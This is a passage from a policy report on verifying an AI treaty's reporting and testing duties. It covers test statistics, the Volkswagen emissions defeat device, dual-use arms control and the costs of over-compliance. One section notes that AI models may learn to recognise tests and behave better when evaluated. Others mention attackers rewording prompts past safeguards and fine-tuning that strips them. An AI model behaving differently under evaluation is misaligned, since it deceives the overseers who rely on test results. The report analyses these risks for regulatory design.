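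AI makes this harder because engineers usually can't confine a change to one part of a model. Further training adjusts many parameters at once, and training meant to improve a model's programming may also improve its hacking. The FDA's method also depends on software with a narrow purpose, such as detecting strokes, while a general model has thousands of uses. An advance plan for a general model would have to describe each update and limit its results in every dangerous field.

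### What clean test results can prove

Engineers can often show that a bridge is strong by loading it well beyond normal use, because a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will almost certainly hold 50. Passing a demanding test does not give the same assurance about software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that particular, non-obvious combinations of events cause software to fail, so success on one input is only weak evidence of success on the next. Testers therefore have to count failures over many trials.

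If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that rate is about

p = 3 ÷ n

The test numbers in the previous section follow from this rule. To show that a model misbehaves less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

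In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied similar mathematics to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose an aircraft's control system must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. The requirement is not excessive, because even a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would leave about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini.

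Fixing the bugs that tests reveal doesn't remove the limit. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after engineers removed one bug, and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. The serious bugs tend to appear first, so each further improvement takes longer. One study of large systems cited by Littlewood and Strigini found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

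A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody can put an upper limit on the harm from a bad repair, so engineers need a long new period without failures before they can trust the software as much as they did before the repair. The same applies to an updated AI model. Three million trials without a failure on a model's March version are evidence about its April version only to the extent that testers have reason to think the two behave alike.

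A developer might offer its good record instead. If all n of its products have succeeded and an observer has no other knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will succeed at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh would still have a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of being unsafe.

Some AI models are easier to test than the aviation figures suggest. A flight computer handles perhaps ten inputs a second continuously, and testers usually can't run it much faster. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. A chatbot is easier to test because testers can run thousands of copies in parallel. At the speeds used earlier, one chip running a model with 200 billion parameters takes about a second to produce a 1,000-token answer, so 100 chips could produce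 three million answers in about eight hours. If each trial were a long agent task that used five million tokens, three million trials would take 10,000 chips about 17 days, which would be expensive but possible for a large developer.

Cheaper computing lets engineers simulate very large numbers of tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their work and observed that this had made the reliability of the test equipment and of the method for marking results more important. If an AI grader misses 40% of a model's dangerous answers, testers need five million trials instead of three million to support the one-in-a-million claim. If it also wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, people will have to read about 50,000 of them.

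The trials must also represent how people will use the model. Testing a model on three million ordinary questions may show that it rarely helps an ordinary customer do harm by accident, but it gives little evidence of how the model will respond to an attacker who searches for a wording that defeats its safeguards. In the reference case, this limit matters more than the number of trials, because the two governments worry mainly about deliberate misuse and loss of control.

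### Checking how developers work

Aviation regulators mostly rely on a standard for the whole software development process, DO-178C, rather than asking software makers to prove a failure rate. According to the FAA, the standard, which comes from the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE, sets objectives for planning, writing and checking software, describes activities that meet them, and lists the evidence a company should keep. The requirements get stricter as the consequences of failure get worse, with 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the lowest level that has any. The US and European regulators both accept the standard but don't require it. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), a company may use another method if it provides an equivalent level of safety and the European agency approves it.

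An earlier version of the standard set no numerical limit on software errors. The stated reason was that nobody could estimate them reliably enough. Littlewood and Strigini thought this amounted to requiring a very low failure rate while accepting evidence that could not show it. By 2011 they found others using their argument to defend the standard, claiming that it was pointless to demand numerical proof. They replied that engineers still had little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices worked, because the industry had not collected it.

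A process check can also miss a bad design. In both 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software pushed the plane's nose down because a sensor gave a false reading. The software largely did what its specification required, but the specification was flawed because it let the software act on one sensor.

AI developers could copy parts of this system, such as keeping records of every version and having people outside the development team check the tests. Other parts would transfer badly, such as tracing each safety requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, because no one writes a model's parameters line by line. Process checks, like safety cases, would also reveal too much to a rival, so they fit better in national regulation than in an international agreement.

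### Products that detect the test

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The software used signals such as speed, air pressure, engine running time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. The car ran its full pollution controls during the test but reduced them on the road, where it emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

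The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, discovered the problem after hiring engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions in ordinary driving. It had expected to find that American cars were cleaner than European ones. Using portable equipment, the engineers found that two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit on the road, although both had passed in the laboratory. After the group published the results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator retested them and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, when American regulators were refusing to approve its diesels for the following year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat the tests.

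Companies were making deceptive products before they used software to do it. In the early 1970s Volkswagen paid $120,000 to settle a US complaint about temperature switches that turned off pollution controls in the cold. Software later made this kind of deception more precise and harder to find by inspecting the car, but comparing emissions in the laboratory with emissions on the road still exposed it.

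AI models raise a further problem because they may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's software was strong evidence of fraud. A model that behaves better in tests is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing by its developer, so a rival should not treat that behaviour alone as a breach. The rival can still use the same remedy and compare a released model's test results with its behaviour in ordinary use, but it cannot do this for a military model that the state never releases.

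### Published code and free speech

American courts might prevent the US government from keeping a promise to control the release of AI models. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued. In Bernstein v. United States, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the Constitution. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules unlawfully restricted speech before publication. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final ruling on the question.

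American export rules still generally exclude software that its owner has published for anyone to obtain. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls among 42 states, makes a similar exception. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted models whose parameters the developer had published, so publication, which nobody can reverse, would have been the least controlled form of release. The Trump administration abandoned the whole rule in May.

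The legal obstacle may be smaller than these cases suggest. Bernstein wrote his code to communicate ideas to other cryptographers, but a person would learn almost nothing from reading a file of 200 billion model parameters. In another encryption case in 2000, a different appeals court held that code was protected speech but that courts could also consider what the code does. No court has settled how this applies to model parameters.

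A treaty couldn't settle whether the US government may constitutionally stop a company from publishing an untested model, because the Supreme Court held in Reid v. Covert (1957) that an international agreement can't override constitutional rights. China's government faces no comparable obstacle and could probably block publication more easily. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask whether an American promise to do the same would survive a lawsuit. The reporting duty is easier to defend legally, because it only requires a company to provide facts about its use of computing power and doesn't stop it from publishing anything.

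### What a finished model hides

Inspectors can measure plutonium's isotopes to estimate how long the fuel spent in a reactor and when the plutonium was separated from it. A model's file contains much less evidence of how the model was trained. Two models with 200 billion parameters both take up 400 gigabytes, even if one trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. The first run used 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second used 1.8 × 10²⁵, so only the second would exceed the EU's threshold. Better performance would suggest a larger run, but better data or methods could also explain it.

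Drug testing has the same weakness in one respect, because a chemist can identify what is in a pill but not whether the company falsified the clinical trial. Drug regulators therefore examine trial records and visit factories. AI developers could keep similar evidence by saving a model's parameters at regular intervals during training. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of training and check that it leads from one saved copy to the next. If a developer saved 1,000 copies, repeating ten intervals chosen at random would take about 1% of the original computation. This would give the inspector about an 89% chance of catching a developer that had faked a fifth of the intervals, but only about a 10% chance if the developer had faked just ten.

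This check would need access to the training data and could confirm only a run that the state had declared. To find an undeclared run, monitors would have to look for the site where it took place.

### Why a training run resembles an industrial plant

A programmer can write dangerous software on a laptop at home, but a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires far more physical equipment. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. A site with 100,000 of these chips therefore needs about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. It also needs a grid connection, extensive cooling equipment and chips from an industry that War on the Rocks describes as concentrated and often brittle.

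The comparison has limits. War on the Rocks distinguishes finding a secret cluster from attributing a training run spread across several companies or countries. In the second case, monitors might know about every data centre involved without realising that the centres were all training one model. A chemical plant also tends to make the same product for years, while a data centre can switch from training a model to serving customers within a day. Even so, these are problems of measuring an industrial activity, which is much easier than finding every person who might write a program.

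### Two tests for dual-use technology

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, gives a more systematic way to compare AI with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses, based on two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, given what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. If the uses look alike, checking compliance requires closer inspection. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If they use it almost everywhere, an inspector checking one weapon may learn secrets about many other things.

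Arms control has the best prospects when a technology has few uses and the military ones are easy to recognise, and the worst when the technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike. Vaynman and Volpe call the latter combination a "dead zone". In it, the conflict between showing compliance and protecting secrets is most severe.

A nuclear plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so other states can't tell its purpose from outside. But nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy, so inspectors who visit them learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspections might be a cover for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

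Biology began in a similar position. Vaynman and Volpe judge that until about 1953, biological technology had limited uses, and its military uses were hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Molecular biology then spread the technology through medicine, farming and industry, although biological weapons kept a narrow role in armed forces. The 1972 convention that bans these weapons has no inspection system.

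Military and space rockets became easier to tell apart between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both, so the United States asked to inspect both missile and space sites. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed after that request. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this partly to the change in the rockets, not only to better satellites.

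By the 1980s, military and civilian uses of satellites had become harder to tell apart. Armed forces and businesses both relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A 1984 Reagan administration report warned that disclosing enough information to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk".

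Vaynman and Volpe divide 24 technologies into 29 historical cases and find strong support for their theory in 23. They classified the cases themselves, and only five fall in the dead zone, so the pattern is suggestive rather than precise. They expect efforts to control military AI to fail because civilian and military systems will look alike and both will appear almost everywhere.

That forecast applies less clearly to the reference case. Vaynman and Volpe left the means of production and components such as microprocessors out of their data because these are not weapons in themselves. A training cluster is much closer to a means of production than to a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the technologies they left out would probably belong in the dead zone, and that no international agreement limits them. But they also say that states had little to gain from limiting those technologies,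 so the lack of agreements doesn't show that verification was impossible.

The reporting duty also avoids the hardest part of the first test, which is judging what a model is for. It covers every training run above the threshold, whether the model will write advertisements or plan air strikes, so monitors only have to tell a large run from other uses of the same chips. This is still difficult, but less so. The second test remains a serious obstacle because banks, hospitals, armies and intelligence agencies may all use the same data centres. War on the Rocks warns that even records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing base is.

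| What governments regulate | Can outsiders tell permitted from forbidden use? | How widespread is it? | Can its owner stop or recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Only with inspections | Few uses | Yes, and inspectors can count it |
| Biological technology | Rarely, even with inspections | Throughout medicine and industry | Not once an agent spreads |
| A large training run | Partly, if the rule concerns only its size | Most industries use the same chips | Yes, until it ends |
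| A finished model | Rarely | Almost everywhere | Only while the developer holds the only copies |

Training therefore resembles nuclear production in some ways, while a finished model is more like a biological agent.

### What a treaty should change

The reporting duty needs few special rules for software. The two states can count chips and compare a site's power use with its declaration, much as nuclear inspectors compare material with accounts. They do need to require record-keeping during the run, because the records can't be recovered from the finished model. They could also allow large runs only at registered sites, which would make them easier to distinguish from other computing, as silos made missiles easier to distinguish from space rockets.

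Because so many people use these sites, inspectors should see only what they need. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go, and the INF Treaty ended its inspections after a set period. Similar limits on time and place would help with AI, but an end date would work poorly because states will keep building new clusters.

The testing duty needs larger changes. The rule for publishing a model's parameters should be stricter than the rule for hosting it, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published parameters. For instance, the two states could require a developer to host a new model for 60 days before publishing its parameters, and test it as ordinary customers during that time. The United States would need legal advice on whether it could impose that delay. If it couldn't impose it, it should tell China before signing,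 and the two governments could limit the rule to models that companies sell as a service.

Each developer could submit an FDA-style plan for updates, stating which changes it expects and what results would trigger a full retest. The amount of extra computation should not be the only trigger, because a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards. Each update would need at least a short check of those safeguards, and any update that raised a dangerous skill above an agreed level would need a full retest.

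The treaty should not require proof that testing can't provide. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power once required engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was called on to act, however good it seemed. Plants therefore needed separate safety systems. For a hosted AI model, the equivalent would be checks on customers and monitoring that still work when the model misbehaves. A downloadable model has no such backup, because whoever runs it can switch the monitoring off.

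Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate behaviour than to limit what others build. States could, for example, ban AI-driven attacks on power grids, because a victim could see the damage without inspecting anyone's models. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a state could respond only after the harm was done. That delay may be tolerable if the attacker can stop the attack. But once a developer has published a model's parameters, punishing the developer would not remove the copies, so regulating behaviour is a poor substitute for testing the model before publication.

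## The costs of doing more than the agreement requires

A government that joins the reference-case agreement will mostly worry that its rival will do too little, but it can also lose by doing more than the agreement requires. Some extra effort is worthwhile, for example when a company tests for a danger the negotiators overlooked. Extra effort is wasteful when it comes from unclear wording or fear of a penalty and makes neither state safer.

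### Four forms of over-compliance

Legislators may add duties when they write a treaty into national law, a practice Europeans call gold-plating. If the treaty's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a legislature might set its own at 10²⁵ and require a public report as well.

Companies may report everything to be safe. A lawyer who isn't sure whether later training stages count will advise the company to declare the run, because a needless declaration takes a few hours of work, while missing a required one could lead to a large fine.

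Companies may also abandon lawful work. A cloud provider might turn away every customer who wants to train a model, or a developer might cancel a project that the treaty allows.

One state may read an agreement more strictly than its rival does. In 1985 the Reagan administration decided that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test new kinds of space-based missile defence, but said it would keep to the stricter reading as a matter of policy, so by its own account it was doing more than the treaty required.

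### The controls on intrusion software

All four forms appeared after 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to its list of controlled exports. During the Arab Spring, activists had found that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. Britain and France then persuaded the other members to control "intrusion software" (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The term covered software that was designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections and that either extracted data or changed how a program ran so that it would carry out outside instructions.

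The members controlled the products that operate or communicate with intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. They meant the controls to catch the surveillance kits that companies sell to police and intelligence agencies. But security researchers write similar code to prove that a flaw is real, and some protective software also alters how other programs run. Officials who had helped draft the controls said they never meant to catch legitimate research tools, according to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*.

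The United States made the problem worse when it proposed its own version in May 2015. Companies would have needed licences to export commercial products that test a network by attacking it. They might also have needed a licence to send any exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) abroad, or even to show it to a foreign colleague. The proposal removed existing exemptions for widely sold software and offered none for research. The Commerce Department published a long set of answers to common questions, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said they created more confusion than clarity.

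Security companies, independent researchers and human rights groups all objected. WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) describes a "deluge" of comments, many warning that the rule would discourage the research that finds and fixes flaws. By late July, Commerce officials were saying they would write a new version, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) reported.

Some companies had already changed their plans. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of Mobile Pwn2Own, a Tokyo contest that pays hackers for finding flaws in phones so that manufacturers can fix them. Japan had adopted the controls by then, but no government had banned the contest. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said the company's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the rules and had decided that the legal uncertainty was too great.

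Changing the international text took much longer than withdrawing the American draft. In March 2016 the US government said it would try to remove the controls, but in December it failed to persuade the other 40 members even to narrow them. Meanwhile Israel, which isn't a member but copies the Wassenaar list into its own law, considered a more rigorous definition but within months greatly reduced its licence requirements instead.

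In December 2017 the members agreed on amendments. The controls would now cover software designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, rather than everything that communicates with it. The amendments also exempted updates authorised by a computer's owner and technology shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advised the American delegation, wrote in The Hill that the aim was to prevent unintended harm to internet defences. But Hinck points out that the broad definition of intrusion software remained, so it was unclear how far the changes helped legitimate products used for other purposes. The United States put the controls into effect only in March 2022, with an exception for much ordinary security work.

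An AI treaty could easily repeat this mistake when it requires testing. To find out whether a model can help an attacker, testers have to write attacks, remove safeguards and share the results. A rule against spreading dangerous capabilities could therefore apply to the testers too, unless it exempts their work from the start.

### Apps that disappeared

The most widely cited measurement of over-regulation in software concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to protect personal data and get consent for many uses of it, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Around the time the law took effect, the number of apps that disappeared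 each quarter rose from about 100,000 to 600,000. About a third of all apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

The apps that vanished had few users. The new apps that were never released may have mattered more, because developers can rarely predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, which suggests that the law discouraged good ideas as well as poor ones. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by about a third, not counting the value of better privacy.

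These estimates depend on the GDPR having caused the decline, but the study had no unaffected group with which to test this. About 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared in the year after the law took effect, but so did between 38% and 50% of those from six countries outside the EU. The GDPR may have affected developers everywhere, since it protects EU residents wherever an app comes from, but another cause could have produced the same pattern.

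Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed Google's clean-up of its app store as a cause of the fall in app numbers. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps for the first time in ten years, and more than 116,000 disappeared on a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had noted that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear, but this doesn't settle whether the GDPR or the clean-up was responsible, because Google was also removing apps that used such data without a privacy policy.

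The Oxford criticism seriously weakens the figure for lost apps. It weakens the figure for new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out could not have directly affected. Their survey of 650 German developers gives more direct but smaller figures. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey could not include developers who had already gone out of business. A Baden-Württemberg state research programme helped pay for the work.

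Not all of these withdrawals were over-compliance. A developer who removes an app because it can't protect its users' data is doing what the law intends. But one respondent removed several small apps to reduce risk because the legal situation was uncertain, and those apps may have been lawful.

### Customers that banks dropped

Banks face a similar choice under rules against money laundering, because a bank that serves a criminal may be fined heavily. *Understanding Bank De-Risking and its Effects on Financial Inclusion* describes banks in the United States, Britain and Australia closing the accounts of money-transfer firms, charities, foreign embassies and other banks. De Koker and Casanovas (2024) treat such closures as judgments that the customer isn't worth the compliance risk.

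*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) measured some of the damage, using confidential records of international banks that had stopped handling cross-border payments for local banks in emerging Europe. Companies that borrowed from the affected local banks exported less and replaced only part of the lost exports with domestic sales, so their revenue and employment fell. A later version of *Broken Relationships* (Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues) found that small and medium-sized companies suffered most and that some closed. Many global banks have cut back these payment services, especially in low-income countries, according to IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade*.

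It is harder to say how much of this the rules caused. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets them, replied that banks also dropped customers because the accounts earned too little. Between 2011 and 2019 the value of cross-border payments rose by 22% even as the number of banking relationships fell, so the decline seems to have harmed particular countries and companies rather than world trade as a whole.

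A cloud provider under an AI agreement could reason in the same way. Suppose a small customer brings it $20,000 a year in profit, and the provider would be fined $10 million if the customer hid a training run. If the provider thinks there is more than a 0.2% chance of that happening in a given year, it is better off refusing the customer. Some refused customers might move to providers outside the agreement, where monitors would know less about them.

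### Reports that nobody has time to read

Excess reporting costs each company little, but it can make the whole system less useful. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled this for banks that must report suspicious transactions. A government fines a bank if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one. The bank therefore reports whenever

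p × d × F > c

where p is the chance that the transaction is laundering, d is the chance that the government discovers unreported laundering, F is the fine, and c is the cost of a report.

Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering, and the bank's checks correctly classify 90% of laundering transactions and 90% of innocent ones. A transaction that looks suspicious then has about an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one that looks innocent has about a 0.11% chance. If a report costs $50 and the government discovers 10% of unreported laundering, the bank will report suspicious transactions once the fine exceeds about $6,000, ignoring the cost of the checks. If the fine exceeds about $446,000, the bank will report every transaction, and the government will know no more about which ones to investigate than if the bank had reported none.

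The model also implies that fines should fall as the government gets better at investigating. If the government discovered 20% of unreported laundering instead of 10%, the bank would start to report everything once the fine reached about $223,000. Officials who respond to a more serious threat by increasing both fines and investigations could therefore end up with worse information.

American data fit this account. Fines rose steeply, and the yearly increase in reports from banks more than doubled after 2001, while prosecutions for money laundering had peaked in 1999. But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, such as new priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

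Evidence from Italy on banks' reports of suspected money laundering is mixed. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors had inspected with banks they had not, before and after the inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, mainly when supervisors followed up with a warning or penalty, and the increase included high-quality reports. This counts against a simple version of the theory that pressure to report produces only low-quality reports, although the researchers worked for the supervisors they were studying. *From (Possible) Detection to Action* (Nazzari and Aziani, 2025) found that between 2009 and 2021 one report in 16 helped an existing criminal case and one in 99 led to a new investigation. It also found signs that accuracy was falling as the number of reports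 grew.

These findings are compatible if pressure adds some useful reports and many useless ones. The number of useful reports officials find then depends on how many reports they can read. Suppose inspectors under an AI agreement can read 500 reports a year, chosen at random. If companies file 1,000 reports and 10 of them matter, the inspectors will find 5 of those on average. If cautious companies file 10,000 and 12 of them matter, the inspectors will find 0.6 on average, with a 54% chance of finding none. To find an average of 5 again, they would have to read nearly 4,200 reports.

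Sorting can solve much of this problem. If software flagged 90% of the reports that matter and only 4% of the others, inspectors would have about 410 reports left, which they could read in full to find about 11 that matter. Declarations of training runs are easy to sort because each gives a number of FLOP, a site and a date. Written accounts of test results and incidents are much harder to sort. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California has yet to make under its AI law. Over-reporting is therefore likely to harm the testing duty more than the reporting duty.

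### Whether the same text binds both states equally

R Street's argument about treaties that constrain only the honest applies in a milder form even if nobody cheats. American companies have cautious lawyers, and they can face lawsuits, press investigations and employees who speak out. A Chinese company can ask officials privately how to read an unclear rule, and a court is unlikely to overrule their answer. Suppose each country has 20 training runs that clearly need a declaration and 20 that arguably do. American companies might declare all 40, while Chinese companies declared only the clear 20. Both states would claim to comply, but China would learn of twice as many runs as the United States would.

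The same difference could affect testing. If the treaty required only "adequate" tests, an American company might spend 90 days testing a model because it feared a lawsuit, while a Chinese regulator told a competitor that 15 days were enough.

Openness also benefits a state by making its promises easier to believe. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the English government could borrow far more after 1688 because Parliament and the courts could stop the king from defaulting. Its debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. Historians dispute how much of this rise the new constitution explains, but it is plausible that similar constraints make treaty promises more credible too. Under the decision rule used earlier, a state that put the chance of cheating at 40% needed a 54% chance of detection, while one that put it at 20% needed none.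 If courts and a free press lowered China's estimate of the chance of American cheating by that much, China might accept an agreement that admitted fewer inspectors to American data centres.

This would reduce what the United States has to reveal, but the United States would learn nothing about China from it. It would also do little to ease China's main worry, since courts and newspapers can't stop a president from leaving an agreement.

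Closed states can also do more than an agreement requires. In 2017 officials in northern China, under orders from Beijing to clean up the air, banned coal heating in some places before gas heating was ready. Schools and homes went without heat until the environment ministry let people burn coal again in December. The affected areas included Hebei, where local officials had earlier hidden pollution to protect their industries but now went too far because they feared their superiors. If China's leaders treated an AI agreement as a priority, officials could overenforce it in the same way, and Chinese companies would find it harder to object in public.

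Openness made companies cautious in response to the Wassenaar controls, but it also let them protest, and the US government gave up its draft rule within about two months. The argument about unequal compliance is therefore strongest where the text is vague and the closed state's leaders don't want to enforce it. A rule that names a number of FLOP and the stages that count leaves both states less room to differ than one that relies on the word "adequate".

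### What compliance with AI rules costs

Estimates of what AI rules cost vary widely, and the funders of those estimates have different interests. A 2021 study funded by the European Commission estimated that meeting the main requirements of its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus the cost of checking compliance. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that receives money from technology companies, used the same study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. The original researchers objected that this figure assumed companies had none of the required safeguards already.

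More recent figures have similar problems. In 2025 Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, paid for a survey in which European businesses estimated that they spent about 40% of their IT budgets on complying with regulation. The estimate covered every kind of regulation, and companies that dislike a rule have reason to guess high. When the Commission proposed to simplify its digital laws that November, it predicted savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but it was promoting its own proposal, and the total included savings from changes to data and cybersecurity rules.

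Paperwork appears to be cheap for the largest developers. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, asked several AI models to estimate the work that New York's proposed RAISE Act would require. The estimates ranged from about 1,000 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $150 an hour, the higher figure comes to $420,000, or 0.3% of the $140 million in chip time for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. AI models are a weak source for such an estimate, but even ten times the higher figure would be only 3% of the cost of chip time.

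Delays can cost far more than the chip time. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, 30 days of unnecessary tests would postpone $150 million in revenue. Some of that money would arrive later, but some customers would go to a competitor. Apple released its main set of AI features in the United States in October 2024 but on iPhones in the EU only at the end of March 2025, a delay it blamed on uncertainty about the EU's competition rules. Apple bore the lost sales, but it also had an interest in persuading the public that the rules were harmful.

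Few small developers could afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the reporting and testing duties would rarely apply to them directly. They could still be harmed if cloud providers turned them away, or if larger companies stopped publishing the models that small developers build on. None of these estimates separates the cost of what a law requires from the cost of what companies do out of caution, so nobody yet knows how much over-compliance with AI rules costs.

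### Ways to limit over-compliance

A safe harbour protects a company from penalties if it follows stated steps. Takáts suggests one for banks with a good reporting record, so that they no longer need to report everything for fear of penalties. A developer could get the same kind of protection if it used an approved method to estimate a run, kept its records and corrected mistakes promptly. It should lose that protection if it knowingly gave false figures. The safe harbour also has to be in the treaty, because one in American law alone wouldn't stop China from calling an honest mistake a breach.

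Takáts also proposes a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. In the earlier example, if a fee raised the cost of a report from $50 to $500, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of almost $4.5 million instead of $446,000, and the lowest fine that produces useful reports would rise from $6,000 to $60,000. In the reference case, a missed large run does more harm than a needless declaration, so a fee should apply only to declarations of runs clearly below the threshold.

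The secretariat could more simply refuse declarations of small runs. Suppose this removed 9,000 of the 10,000 reports, including one of the 12 that mattered. Inspectors checking 500 reports at random would then find 5.5 important ones on average instead of 0.6, which is well worth the loss of one. Runs on the same model would have to be counted together, since a company could otherwise avoid reporting a large run by dividing it into small ones.

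Official guidance helps if it answers the questions companies have. The Commerce Department's answers in 2015 failed partly because the rule they explained was too broad. The Commission's instructions on counting computation are more useful because a company can apply them to its own figures. When the parties to a treaty are rivals, their governments should issue guidance jointly, since each may otherwise interpret the treaty differently. The ABM Treaty set up a joint commission where American and Soviet officials could discuss such questions in private. A similar body for AI could answer a company's question within two weeks and publish the answer without naming the company, so that Chinese and American lawyers would work from the same text.

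Expiry dates are useful for details that age quickly. At the same 2017 meeting, the Wassenaar members relaxed their limits on computers, partly because controls based on performance soon fall behind newer machines, according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). If the 2013 controls on intrusion software had expired after two years unless every member renewed them, the United States could have insisted on better wording in 2015, but instead it needed everyone's consent to change them. However, any member that wanted to protect its surveillance industry could also have let the controls lapse by refusing to renew them. An AI treaty could therefore let its list of tests and exemptions expire every two years while the duties to report and test continued. National legislators could do the same with any requirements they added to the treaty's,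 and would then have to decide again whether those were worth the cost.

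## The costs of doing less than the agreement requires

A state that does less than an agreement requires harms other states first, while the burden of doing more falls mostly on the state that does it. In the reference case, a state might hide a training run on purpose, lack inspectors who could find a run hidden by one of its companies, or sincerely believe that later training stages don't count towards the threshold. In all three cases its rival loses its warning of the run, and at first the rival may not be able to tell which case it faces.

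When a government does less than the agreement requires, its rival's response should depend on the cause. A threat may persuade a government that is cheating to comply, but it won't give a weak regulator the engineers it lacks. If the rule is unclear, neither threats nor more engineers will settle what it means.

A state that fails to have a model tested also puts the public at risk, because the model may harm people in any country. A state that hides a breach is penalized only if someone finds out, so one that admits it can't comply is more certain to be penalized. This is a good reason to treat admissions leniently. Each breach also weakens the agreement by making the other members more suspicious. Under the rule for joining, a more suspicious state needs a better chance of detecting violations.

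### A hidden breach, an open exit and a long dispute

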